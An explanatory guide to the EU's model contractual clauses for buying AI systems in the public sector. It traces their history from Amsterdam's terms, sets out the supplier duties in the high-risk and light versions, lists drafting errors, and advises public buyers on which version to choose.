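# EU model contractual clauses for the public procurement of AI (MCC-AI)

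## What are the model clauses, and where do they come from?

The EU model contractual clauses for the public procurement of AI (MCC-AI) are template terms that a public body can attach to a contract when it buys an AI system. The full version, MCC-AI-High-Risk, has 21 articles and covers systems subject to EU law's strictest product requirements. MCC-AI-Light has 15 articles and covers other AI systems. The Commentary gives guidance on both versions. All three documents come from the Community of Practice on the procurement of AI, a group of public buyers who work together on a European Commission platform.

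The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI (‘MCC-AI-High-Risk’)* (2025) defines the clauses as "a schedule" to a larger agreement, and they bind a supplier only once both sides have signed that agreement. Their use is voluntary. The law firm Covington notes on its blog Inside Privacy that the templates are neither binding nor officially endorsed by the Commission, and the Commentary advises buyers to pick the provisions that suit their case.

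### Why a public buyer needs terms for AI

A city might buy a system to sort residents' complaints. The city is responsible for what happens to each complaint, but the supplier chose the training data, decided what the system should optimise and ran the tests. If a resident asks why her complaint was given low priority, the city official she asks may be unable to explain.

In *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems*, Prinsen and Naves (2023) argue that a city owes its citizens transparency but depends on its suppliers to provide it, because the city needs some insight into how developers built an algorithm and how it works in use. Lydia-José Prinsen managed the City of Amsterdam's public technology programme, and Jeroen Naves, a lawyer at the Dutch firm Pels Rijcken, drafted the European clauses.

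Buyers should secure that insight before signing, while suppliers are still competing for the work. After that, a supplier has little reason to open its test records unless it has already agreed to. Suppliers may also benefit from clear terms. NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, a post on Amsterdam's work, cites the World Economic Forum's view that suppliers look to governments for predictable rules on managing AI risks, beginning with procurement.

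### The AI Act's roles and risk classes

Most of the clauses' substance comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act sorts systems by risk, banning a few practices, such as social scoring, and placing its heaviest product requirements on high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for, or on the product it is part of. The law firm CMS lists biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice among the high-risk areas. Much of this is government work, so public buyers are likely to encounter high-risk systems often. Under recital 46 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, these systems should reach the EU market or go into use only if they comply with mandatory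 requirements.

The Act divides duties between a provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, who uses it under their own authority. When a city buys a finished product, the supplier is usually the provider and the city is the deployer. The clauses call the two sides Supplier and Public Organisation, terms that do not always correspond to provider and deployer. Anyone who supplies the system under the agreement is a Supplier, including a reseller who did not develop it.

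Copying the AI Act's duties into a contract lets a buyer impose them sooner, because they take effect by law in stages. The Commentary describes the clauses as "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable" (quoted in Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement*). The contract also gives the buyer its own claim against the supplier, whereas enforcement of the Act lies mainly with public authorities.

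### From Amsterdam's terms to the 2025 text

The first version of the clauses was the City of Amsterdam's standard terms for algorithmic systems. Naves's *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence* dates these terms to 2018, as do his later drafts. But NGI says the city began working with outside lawyers, procurement experts, suppliers and developers in late 2019, so the date is less certain than the European texts suggest.

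Amsterdam wanted to turn general principles of AI ethics into something a purchasing department could enforce. Its main innovation was to separate the information a city needs in order to account for an algorithm from the information a company may fairly keep secret. The terms distinguish three kinds of transparency:

- Technical transparency concerns the inner workings, such as source code. Except where it buys open source software, the city can demand this only for an audit or where it needs the material to explain a decision.
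- Procedural transparency concerns the system's purpose, the way the supplier developed it, the data and the steps taken against bias. Every supplier must provide it.
- Explainability concerns the individual citizen. The city must be able to name the main factors behind an outcome, and the changes in the input that would have led to a different one.

When the Commission consulted the public on its AI white paper in 2020, Amsterdam joined Helsinki, the innovation foundation Nesta, the Mozilla Foundation and the AI Now Institute in asking for common European procurement requirements. The Commission took up part of the request in its 2021 Coordinated Plan on AI. According to Ni Earcain and Noordzij (2023), it committed in the plan to develop a set of minimal capabilities for algorithms that public bodies could use in contract conditions. It would do this partly through Living-in.EU, a movement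 of European cities and communities working on digital services.

Amsterdam's terms were written with Dutch law in mind and could not simply be reused across the EU. Prinsen and Naves reported that parts of them had no relevance in other jurisdictions. The Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act provided a common European template, and Naves (2023) explained in *Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI* how he combined the two. Section B, on requirements for the system itself, largely follows the proposal's chapter on high-risk AI and adds Amsterdam's provision on explanations. Several of the supplier's further obligations, in Section C, also come from the proposal. The rules on data sets in Section D come from Amsterdam. Naves regarded the last two sections, on registers, audits and costs, as more generic, though the Amsterdam terms had also covered audits.

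Naves shared version 0.9.1 in April 2023 and had it reviewed that spring. Living-in.EU's *Roundtables on Procurement Clauses of AI* (2023) invited legal, technical, procurement and ethics experts to two-hour online sessions on 25 May and 7 June. Participants were to read the draft beforehand and receive the revised text for written comment. Naves asked them whether the clauses were workable, what was missing, and how to handle the vague terms the draft had taken from the proposed Act. According to Living-in.EU's *AI Procurement Clauses* (2024), DG GROW (the Commission's internal market department) and Big Buyers Working Together (a community of large public purchasers) collaborated on the review.

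The text changed a good deal between April and September. *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Naves, 2023) softened several absolute duties. The April draft had required data sets to be free of errors and complete; the September draft required this only as far as possible. The people overseeing a system had to understand its limits "sufficiently" rather than "fully". The September draft also dropped an article on post-market monitoring (tracking a system's performance once it is in use). The supplier's quality management system and the conformity assessment (a check against the agreed requirements before delivery) became optional even for high-risk AI. But the core duty to help explain individual decisions, which had been optional in April, became a default.

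Naves also moved more of the detail into annexes for the parties to fill in. The April draft had put the requirements for resilience against faults and attacks in the article on accuracy and robustness. The September version moved them to an annex and added two new annexes for measures on transparency and human oversight. Living-in.EU's *Procurement Clauses of AI* (2023), an account of a workshop that November, credits the roundtables for the annexes and attributes the September revision as a whole to both the roundtable feedback and the negotiations on the Act, though it is hard to tell from outside who prompted each change.

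The Community of Practice published the revised clauses on 29 September 2023, while Parliament and Council were still negotiating the AI Act. The clauses came in a high-risk and a light version, and translations into all EU languages followed. Naves had accepted from the start that the clauses would come out before the Act. He argued that the proposal already contained good practice that buyers could use, and said he would revise the clauses once the law was final.

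The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024. The revised clauses, labelled "Version February 2025", appeared on 5 March 2025, so sources give either month. Public Buyers Community's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* included the high-risk and light versions and the new Commentary, at first only in English. The European Commission's *Mustervertragsklauseln für die Vergabe öffentlicher Aufträge für Hochrisiko-KI („MVK-KI-Hochrisiko“)* (2025), the German high-risk version, followed in June 2025, along with a German light version and the Commission's Finnish light version (2025). The German texts keep the February 2025 label, so they are translations of the same edition.

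The newest entries in the Public Buyers Community's *Resources*, which run to 15 October 2026, include no edition later than the February 2025 text. The OECD's *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI (MCC-AI-Light)* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, still described that text in May 2026.

### Authorship and official status

Both 2023 drafts open with the same disclaimer, which names Naves of Pels Rijcken as the developer and describes the document as a draft for discussion. It states that the text is not an official EU document and does not reflect a Commission position, that the Commission is not responsible for how people use it, and that nobody can derive rights from it. The September text kept this disclaimer, and the word "draft" on its cover, even though the Public Buyers Community announced it as the finalised clauses and invited public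 bodies to pilot them.

In 2025 the stated author changed from Naves to the European Commission, which now describes the text as a working document that it created itself to support the Community of Practice. The text still carries a disclaimer of official status, and whoever uses it carries "full responsibility for its use in public procurement".

The change is smaller than it looks, because DG GROW and DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, had already worked with Naves on the version that went to the roundtables, according to Living-in.EU. As in 2023, buyers bear the risk if a contract turns out badly and cannot hold the Commission responsible.

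Outside descriptions often overstate the clauses' authority. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for the procurement of high-risk AI* marks the 2025 edition as an adopted policy of the central executive. Oregon State Bar presents the clauses as the Commission's recommended path to compliance and adds that the high-risk version ensures alignment with all regulatory requirements. The disclaimer supports neither reading. Under it, the clauses are without prejudice to the requirements of the AI Act, so those requirements apply in full whatever the contract contains, and a supplier could meet every clause and still breach the Act.

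### What the clauses leave to the rest of the contract

Naves designed the clauses for use with a services contract for the specific purchase and the buyer's general terms and conditions. In the introduction to the September 2023 text, he wrote that those two documents have to cover intellectual property, acceptance, payment, delivery times, applicable law and liability. The 2025 edition no longer has that introduction, but its 21 articles still don't cover these matters. They also don't specify which document prevails if the clauses and the general terms conflict, so a careful buyer will add a rule on this to the main contract.

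The Commentary states that the clauses are not a full agreement and outlines a possible structure for one. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, judged this outline unhelpful because it did little to explain how a buyer should fit the clauses into the wider contract documents.

The clauses deal only with matters that the AI Act covers. Naves expressly excluded duties under other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. A hospital buying a system that processes patient records therefore needs separate data protection terms.

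The clauses leave out some intellectual property matters, but they do settle rights in data. In the 2025 high-risk text, the public body owns all rights in data that it provides, or that the parties create or collect under the contract, including versions the supplier has cleaned, labelled or enriched. The supplier may use this data only to perform the contract, unless an annex allows more, and must by default destroy it on request. Rights in the supplier's own data and in third-party data stay with their owners, but the public body receives a non-exclusive right to use that data as far as the contract requires. An optional paragraph extends this right to further development of the system, by the public body or by another company.

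These provisions do not specify who owns the trained model. Participants in the November 2023 workshop had already found it hard to define who owns data sets once a system has learned from them, and the Living-in.EU account concludes that the parties would have to work it out case by case. This is a serious gap for buyers that want to change suppliers later, and they would need to close it in the main contract.

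The clauses also include two indemnities, which are promises to cover third-party claims. The supplier covers claims over intellectual property, data protection or equivalent rights that arise from the public body's use of the system or of the supplier's data. The public body gives a similar promise for its own data. Neither indemnity covers general liability, so if the system performs badly and the public body loses money, the main contract has to determine what the supplier owes and whether a cap applies.

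The supplier cannot charge extra for the work that the clauses require unless the parties agree otherwise or another clause provides for a fee, as the audit clause does. Bidders therefore have to include the cost of that work in their offers.

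## What does the high-risk version require?

Under the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), the supplier does most of its work before the buyer starts using the system. Articles 2 to 8 set the requirements for the system, and Articles 9 to 14 set the supplier's other duties. Articles 15 to 18 cover data rights and indemnities, Articles 19 and 20 cover a public register and audits, and Article 21 covers costs.

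Three articles are optional: Article 12 on fundamental rights impact assessments, Article 14 on explaining individual decisions and Article 19 on the register. The first two bind the supplier only if the buyer includes them, although the law firm Slaughter and May describes them as requirements. Several individual paragraphs are also optional. The text has no rule for optional wording that a buyer leaves in without deciding whether it applies, so the buyer should either remove the "optional" label or delete the clause before publishing the tender.

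### Definitions that shape the supplier's duties

Most of the supplier's duties refer to the Intended Purpose, which is how the buyer wants to use the system, including the context and conditions of use. It also includes the supplier's instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so a claim in a brochure can become part of the standard the system must meet. But a restriction in the instructions could also narrow the purpose, so the buyer should describe its intended use in full.

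Delivery occurs when the supplier informs the buyer that the system meets all agreed conditions and is ready for use. Because delivery depends only on the supplier's statement, any right for the buyer to test and reject the system must come from the acceptance terms in the main contract.

A Substantial Modification is a change after Delivery that affects compliance with the clauses or alters the Intended Purpose, and that the supplier did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment. After such a change, the supplier must update the documentation and repeat the assessment, and the buyer is entitled to an audit. The 2023 draft by Naves had no exception for foreseen changes. Under the 2025 wording, a supplier that plans for regular retraining in its first assessment can retrain without triggering any of these consequences. The technical documentation has to describe such planned changes,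 and a buyer would benefit from asking for that description with the bid.

### Before Delivery: risks, tests and data

The supplier must set up a risk management system, a documented procedure for finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must cover the AI system's intended use and foreseeable misuse. For example, if a city buys an AI system to rank complaints by urgency, officials might treat a low rank as a sign that a complaint is unfounded.

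The supplier should first remove or reduce risks through design, then add controls for risks it cannot remove, and give the buyer adequate information and, if applicable, training. The article covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. If the city has too few staff to check the rankings, the city remains responsible for that risk.

The supplier decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The 2023 draft required it to judge this "reasonably", but the 2025 text omits the word, which makes the supplier's judgement harder to dispute. A buyer can restore the word or require its own agreement to the decision.

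Before Delivery, the supplier must test whether the system complies with the clauses and whether the measures against risk work. The 2025 edition adds that the supplier must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. For the complaints system, a threshold might limit the share of urgent complaints that the system may rank as routine. Article 2 does not specify who chooses the thresholds, so the buyer should put them in the contract.

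If the buyer asks, the supplier must also test the system in the buyer's environment. A system that performs well on the supplier's computers may do worse with a city's older software or with the way its residents write. By default, the supplier cannot charge extra for this test under Article 21.

Article 3 applies only to systems trained on data. The supplier must have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning the data, and must record where the data came from. It must look for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where the system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if the complaints system ranked one district's complaints low and residents there stopped complaining, the next set of training data would make the district look free of problems.

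The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and they must suit the place and setting where the buyer will use the system. A drafting note states that the article assumes the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data. If only the buyer holds the data, the parties need other arrangements. They may also need other arrangements if the supplier builds on another company's pre-trained model and has never seen its training data, but the note does not cover that case.

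### Before Delivery: human control and the supplier's own checks

Article 6 requires the system to be transparent enough for the buyer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 7 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

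These provisions give the buyer the technical means to overrule the system. The buyer still has to appoint people with the time and authority to do so, and the AI Act requires the deployer to ensure competent oversight.

Article 7.3 contains a drafting error. It requires oversight through one or both of "the following types of measures", but no list follows. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, contains the missing list: measures that the provider builds into the system, and measures that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. A buyer should copy both into the contract, or the parties may disagree about who must provide what.

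Article 7 also omits one of the Act's safeguards for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where this would be disproportionate under the law. A buyer of such a system has to add this requirement to the contract.

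Article 8 requires the system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity. The parties must fill in the details in two annexes, which is why Sanchez-Graells calls the article "an empty shell". The 2025 edition drops the 2023 draft's reference to security by design and by default.

The supplier also needs a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for how it designs, tests and controls its product. This was optional in 2023 and is now mandatory. Article 10 lists twelve elements, including data management, incident reporting and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. In *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, the lawyer Wall suggests that a supplier could meet this requirement by agreeing to keep its certification under ISO 9001, a general quality standard. That may cover much of the list,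 but a buyer should check the certificate against the elements specific to AI.

Under Article 11, which was also optional in 2023, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside body involved. It checks that its quality management meets Article 10, that the technical documentation shows compliance with Articles 2 to 8, and that the development process matches the documentation. The assessment covers compliance with the contract rather than with the AI Act.

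A reseller may struggle to meet these requirements because it may not know how the developer worked. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, criticised the 2023 draft for implicitly assuming that the supplier is the provider under the Act. The definition of Supplier has not changed since. A buyer dealing with a reseller should ask whether the reseller has matching promises from the developer.

### While the buyer uses the system

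From Delivery until the contract ends, the system must continue to meet Articles 2 to 8. The supplier must keep reviewing risks and pass on each new version of its risk documentation without delay. If the supplier has reason to think the system no longer complies, it must correct the problem immediately and inform the buyer, whether or not the buyer has complained.

The buyer has less control over changes. The supplier must update the technical documentation and instructions after a Substantial Modification, but it does not need the buyer's consent to make one. The clauses also contain no separate duty to report serious incidents to the buyer, although the supplier's quality management must include procedures for reporting them. A buyer that wants a consent right or a separate reporting duty would need to add it to the main contract.

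The system must automatically log events that help people trace risks and Substantial Modifications. The supplier keeps the logs under its control for the whole term and hands them over at the end, but an optional paragraph gives the buyer real-time access. Most buyers will want that access because deployers' duties under the AI Act include keeping logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, but the contract can give the buyer access earlier.

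Two optional articles also help a public body meet its own responsibilities. Under Article 12, the supplier must cooperate when the buyer assesses how its use of the system may affect fundamental rights. Under Article 19, the supplier must provide the latest technical documentation and instructions on request, let the buyer publish that information, and help with registration. Public authorities that use high-risk AI have registration duties under the Act, so they have good reason to include Article 19. Suppliers may resist it because it lets the buyer publish details of cybersecurity measures and test reports. The parties could agree on a shorter version for publication.

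### Explaining a decision to the person affected

If the buyer includes Article 14, the supplier must help explain decisions, for example to a resident who asks why her complaint received a low priority. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The supplier must also provide the technical information needed for the explanation, which the buyer may share with the resident so that she can verify how the system produced its output. A further optional paragraph extends the duty to the source code, the data sets, the choice of model and its parameters, and information on performance.

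The Schufa case shows what can happen without such a clause. As D'Orazio describes in *The Contractual Governance of AI between the Public and Private Sectors*, Schufa, a German scoring company, sent a bank a customer's credit score, and the bank refused her a loan. The bank lacked the information to explain the score, and Schufa had no duty to explain it because it had not made the decision. D'Orazio attributes the problem to a contract that did not oblige Schufa to give the bank this information. He also finds that the standard terms of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI do not provide for such transfers and prohibit customers from disclosing information they obtain under the agreement.

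The 2025 text is weaker here than the 2023 draft, which made the duty to explain mandatory. It drops Amsterdam's test of explainability (the main factors behind an outcome and the input changes that would alter it). It also omits the buyer's express right to use the supplier's information in legal proceedings, which a city would need if the resident took it to court. A buyer can copy both provisions from the 2023 draft.

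D'Orazio argues that the AI Act may fill part of the gap. The Act requires providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret outputs, and in his reading this duty automatically becomes part of a contract for high-risk AI. If courts accept this, a buyer whose contract omits Article 14 could still claim that information. But the duty concerns the instructions for use and probably would not extend to source code.

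### Data at the end of the contract, and the indemnities

The contract determines who owns the data, but Article 17 gives the buyer a broad right to receive copies. On request, the supplier must hand over the latest version of the buyer's data in a common file format of the buyer's choice. It must also hand over its own data sets and those of third parties, unless Annex B excludes them. A supplier that overlooks the annex could therefore have to give the buyer its training data.

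Suppliers will usually want to exclude some data sets from the handover, and licences may prevent them from passing on third-party data. Under a footnote to Annex B, excluding a data set does not reduce the supplier's duties on transparency and explanation. Baker McKenzie considered the 2023 provisions on intellectual property in data sets less robust than is usual in such contracts and advised adapting them to the jurisdiction and the deal. That advice still applies because the 2025 edition hardly changes those provisions.

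A buyer that intends to keep using the system after the contract ends should include optional Article 2.12, which requires the supplier to provide the information the buyer needs to run the risk management system itself. The supplier's duty to keep the system compliant ends with the contract, whether or not the buyer includes this article.

In 2023 the supplier's indemnity covered only claims about data sets, and the 2025 edition extended it to the buyer's use of the system. The supplier's and the buyer's indemnities both include claims by supervisory authorities. Neither provision caps the indemnity or sets out how claims are handled, such as who conducts the defence.

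Both indemnities extend to "equivalent rights". D'Orazio thinks this probably includes rights under the AI Act, such as the right to an explanation. On that reading, the supplier would have to cover a resident's claim that she never received an explanation. The 2023 wording suggests a narrower meaning, since it gave knowledge and unlawful competition as examples of equivalent claims. A buyer that wants the wider cover should name the AI Act in the clause.

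### Audits as the means of enforcement

Only Article 20 sets both a deadline for repair and a legal consequence for missing it. The buyer may audit the supplier once per calendar year or in relation to any Substantial Modification. The article does not contain the words "at any time during the term", which the Oregon State Bar uses to describe this right. Between audits, the buyer can demand all information needed to demonstrate compliance.

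The supplier has to give the auditors the information they require, explain its risk management, make staff available for interviews and let the auditors into its premises. The buyer can conduct the audit itself or appoint an independent auditor. The results go into a report, and the buyer may publish its conclusions.

If the report shows defects, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for repairing them. A supplier that misses the deadline is "in default by operation of law", so the buyer does not have to send a further notice of default. The clauses do not specify the consequences of default. Damages, penalties and termination depend on the main contract and the applicable law, and the buyer may gain little from establishing the default if the main contract lacks suitable terms.

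The wording also contains a serious error, which dates from the 2023 draft. The supplier must repair defects if it fails to meet its obligations "under this article", meaning Article 20, on audits. Taken literally, this means a supplier that cooperates fully with the auditors but has a poor risk management system has nothing to repair under that article. It would still have to take corrective action under Article 13, but Article 13 has no deadline set by the buyer and no automatic default. The buyer should replace "this article" with a reference to the clauses as a whole.

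The buyer pays any auditor it appoints, whatever the audit finds. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit reveals a breach. The supplier cannot suspend its work because of a dispute over the fee. A small municipality may find an annual audit too expensive, and would then have to rely mainly on its right to information.

### What the annexes must contain

The eight annexes contain the details of the purchase. Annexes C and D list what the supplier's documents must cover, and the parties must fill in the other six.

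| Annex | Related articles | Required content |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A description of the system and its intended use |
| B | 3, 15 to 17 | The data sets for training, validation and testing, sorted by owner, with rights of use and duties to destroy or hand over |
| C | 4, 19 | The technical documentation: design, development, data, tests, performance, cybersecurity and risk management |
| D | 4, 19 | The instructions for use: accuracy, known risks, input data, oversight measures, maintenance and logs |
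| E | 6 | Measures to ensure transparency |
| F | 7 | Measures to ensure human oversight, if the buyer includes optional Article 7.5 |
| G | 8 | Required levels of accuracy |
| H | 8 | Measures for robustness, safety and cybersecurity |

Annex C is the most demanding annex. The supplier has to document what the system optimises for, which trade-offs the developers made, where the training data came from and how accurate the system is for particular groups of people. The documentation must include test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. The 2025 edition drops the 2023 draft's requirement for examples of when not to use the system. Such examples are useful, and a buyer could put the requirement back.

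Annexes E, F and G contain only a one-line instruction each. Annex H is slightly more detailed. It requires the system to withstand faults as far as possible and to resist attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data. Annex G requires only levels of accuracy, but Article 8 also relies on it for the metrics, and a figure such as 95% means little unless the parties agree on what it measures.

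### Other drafting errors to correct

Besides the errors in Articles 7.3 and 20.3, a buyer should correct several others before using the text:

- **Intended Purpose:** The definition refers to Annex B, which lists data sets. The description of the intended use is in Annex A. The 2023 draft had the same mistake.
- **Risk documentation:** Article 2.10 requires the supplier to update the documentation "described in article 2.7", but that paragraph concerns testing. The correct reference is 2.9. The 2023 draft had this right, and the error arose when the 2025 edition added paragraphs.
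- **Monitoring data:** Article 2.2(c) relies on data from a post-market monitoring system, but no article requires the supplier to set one up. The parties need to agree who will collect the data.
- **Risk measures:** Article 2.2(d) requires measures only against the risks of intended use, whereas Article 2.6 covers all the risks that the supplier has identified, including those of misuse. The buyer should extend 2.2(d) to match.
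- **Ownership of public data:** Article 15 refers throughout to "Publication Organisation Data Sets". The defined term is "Public Organisation Data Sets".
- **Planned changes:** Point 2.7 of Annex C refers to point 2.5 for changes that the supplier planned in advance. They are in point 2.6.
- **Simpler software:** Annex A allows the parties to include an algorithmic system that is not AI under the Act, but the 2025 definition of "AI System" repeats the Act's own criteria. A buyer that wants to cover simple rule-based software has to widen the definition, or the supplier could argue that none of the clauses apply to it.

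## How does the light version differ, and which one should a buyer use?

MCC-AI-Light has six fewer articles than the high-risk version, but its requirements for the AI system itself are almost the same. Articles 2 to 8 are nearly unchanged in both official translations of the light text, the European Commission's German *Mustervertragsklauseln für die Vergabe öffentlicher Aufträge für KI ohne hohes Risiko* (2025) and Dutch *Modelcontractbepalingen voor overheidsopdrachten op het gebied van AI zonder hoog risico* (2025).

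Under the light version, the supplier must still manage risks, check its training data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It must also write the same technical documentation, where relevant to the system. A small company that sells a city a chatbot about waste collection would therefore have to give the city signed test reports and an account of what the system optimises for. Marxen (2025) also concluded, in slides for a German conference, that the two versions largely match.

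Most of the differences concern the supplier's organisation and the buyer's means of enforcement:

| Matter | MCC-AI-High-Risk | MCC-AI-Light |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the AI system | The AI Act's criteria, plus Annex A | Annex A alone |
| Quality management system | Article 10 | None |
| Conformity assessment | Article 11 | None |
| Help with a fundamental rights impact assessment | Article 12, optional | Article 10, standard |
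| Correction of faults | Article 13 | Article 9.3 |
| Help with explaining individual decisions | Article 14, optional | Article 11, standard |
| Data rights and indemnities | Articles 15 to 18 | Articles 12 to 15 |
| Public register | Article 19, optional | None |
| Proof of compliance on request | Article 20.1 | Article 9.2 |
| Audit, with a deadline for repairs | Article 20 | None |
| No extra fee by default | Article 21 | None |

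Buyers should compare the two versions directly, because published comparisons contain errors. The Oregon State Bar, for example, says that only the high-risk version includes the supplier's optional help with risk management after the contract ends, but both versions include it. It also calls the high-risk version's transparency article more demanding, although the light version's is much longer.

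### What the buyer gives up with the light version

The light version omits the audit article, so the buyer cannot insist on visiting the supplier's premises or interviewing its staff. The buyer also loses the only provision that puts the supplier in default if it misses a repair deadline. Under Article 9, the supplier must still prove compliance on request and correct faults immediately, and the technical documentation must allow an outside expert to assess the system.

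The light version also has no rule on costs, which could cause disputes. If the city asks for a test on its own computers or for help explaining a decision, the supplier may try to charge for the work, and the main contract would have to settle who pays. The light version gives the city no general right to publish the documentation either, so a city that keeps a public register of its algorithms needs to add Article 19 of the high-risk version.

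Quality management and the conformity assessment can both be expensive for a small supplier, so leaving them out is easier to justify than leaving out the audit right. An audit right costs the supplier little unless the buyer uses it, and even then the buyer normally pays for the audit. Most buyers using the light version would benefit from copying Articles 20 and 21 from the high-risk text and adapting the names and cross-references.

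The light version is stricter in a few places. Its definition of Substantial Modification has no exception for changes the supplier planned in advance, so regular retraining that affects compliance would oblige the supplier to update its documentation. The German translation of the light version also requires the supplier to judge the remaining risk reasonably, a condition the 2025 high-risk text no longer contains. The Dutch translation doesn't contain it either, so a buyer should check this point in its own language version.

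Article 6 of the light version sets out what the instructions for use must contain, and Annex D repeats most of it. Article 6 also refers to changes that the "provider" planned at the time of the initial conformity assessment, although the light version neither defines a provider nor requires such an assessment. The errors in Articles 2.10 and 7.3 and in the definition of Intended Purpose appear in both versions. The Dutch translation of the light version is labelled "MCC-AI-High-Light" in its title.

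### Why are two protections optional only for high-risk AI?

A buyer that uses the light version unchanged gets the supplier's help with a fundamental rights impact assessment and with explaining individual decisions. A buyer of high-risk AI gets this help only if it includes the optional articles in the contract. One would expect the reverse, since high-risk systems are more likely to affect people's rights. The Oregon State Bar quotes the Commentary and notes the difference but doesn't explain it.

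The drafters may have thought that the contract did not need to cover both matters because the AI Act already does so for high-risk systems. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation.

But both duties fall on the deployer, and neither article obliges the supplier to help. The instructions for use that the Act requires from the provider may be too general to explain one resident's case. A buyer of high-risk AI should therefore include Articles 12 and 14 in the contract unless it has a specific reason not to.

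### Choosing between the versions

The buyer should start with the AI Act's classification. A system that assesses who is eligible for housing benefit falls within the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the high-risk version is the natural choice. A system that sorts complaints about broken street lights probably does not.

The Commentary recommends the light version for systems that are not high-risk but whose use could still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the Oregon State Bar. The street light system might qualify if it consistently ranked complaints from one district too low. The Commentary still advises buyers to include some safeguards when a system poses no clear risk, according to the law firm Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*.

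A buyer need not use the whole light version. The Oregon State Bar considers even this version excessive in many cases, such as for a tool that drafts marketing content when staff check the content and take responsibility for it. A buyer of such a tool might keep only the instructions for use, the security requirements and the data rights.

Either version can also cover software that is not AI under the Act. *Proposition de clauses contractuelles types pour la passation de marchés* (Naves, 2023) accepts this in the introduction to the 2023 light text, for simple rule-based systems whose effect on people or society justifies it. A formula that awards points to families on a housing waiting list, for example, can do as much harm as a trained model. The light version suits such software as its definition of an AI system stands, but a buyer using the high-risk version has to widen the definition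 first.

The buyer can also use the high-risk version for a system that the Act does not class as high-risk. It might do so if errors would have serious consequences and it wants the full set of checks. This puts a heavier burden on bidders, which could discourage small companies from competing.

### Can a supplier choose the lighter terms by classifying its own system?

In 2023, while Parliament and Council were still negotiating the Act, Sanchez-Graells warned that the final law might let providers assess for themselves whether a system was high-risk. Providers could then understate the risk to avoid the Act's heavier duties. He expected the same problem with the model clauses, because public buyers could also choose the light version for convenience.

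The Act as adopted partly confirms his fear. Article 6 keeps a list of high-risk uses, but a provider may conclude that its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk. The exemption covers systems that:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review; or
- prepare for an assessment that falls within a listed use.

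A listed system that profiles people can never use the exemption, so a tool that scores job applicants on their personal characteristics remains high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system and share that documentation with the authorities on request. The 2024 text of the Act also requires the provider to register the exempt system. The Commission proposed ending this requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act. A buyer should therefore check the amended text before relying on the register.

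Both versions are voluntary, and the buyer normally chooses one before it publishes the tender, so the provider's assessment of its system does not determine which clauses apply. If the buyer attaches the high-risk version, a supplier that considers its system exempt still has to accept those terms or decline to bid.

Sanchez-Graells's concern about buyers is harder to answer. A buyer without technical staff may accept the supplier's label. In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) advise customers against this because how a customer deploys, integrates or modifies a system can change its legal treatment. The clauses also don't prevent a buyer from choosing the light version to save effort.

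A buyer can reduce this risk by adding a short clause that requires the supplier to hand over its written assessment under Article 6, promise that the classification is correct, and accept the high-risk version if an authority later disagrees. The Act does not require the supplier to show its assessment to customers, so the buyer has to ask for it. The clause belongs in the tender documents because EU procurement law limits changes to a contract after its award.

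Sanchez-Graells also warned that buyers who start from the light version may overlook protections found only in the other version. The light version still lacks the terms on audits and registers. But he also listed corrective action as missing, though Article 9 of the 2023 light text already required it.

### How much did the 2025 update change?

Sanchez-Graells called the 2025 update "really minor" and thought it mainly tightened references to the Act. He is largely right about Article 8, the example he used. The update added a paragraph to that article preserving the Act's own requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and removed a few phrases.

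The changes to Article 5 matter more. The 2023 draft required the logging functions to match the state of the art and any recognised standards, and it let the buyer name a particular standard. The 2025 text requires only that the system can record the relevant events automatically. Sanchez-Graells had criticised the 2023 draft for relying so heavily on outside standards, but the update removed this reference to them without adding another requirement in its place.

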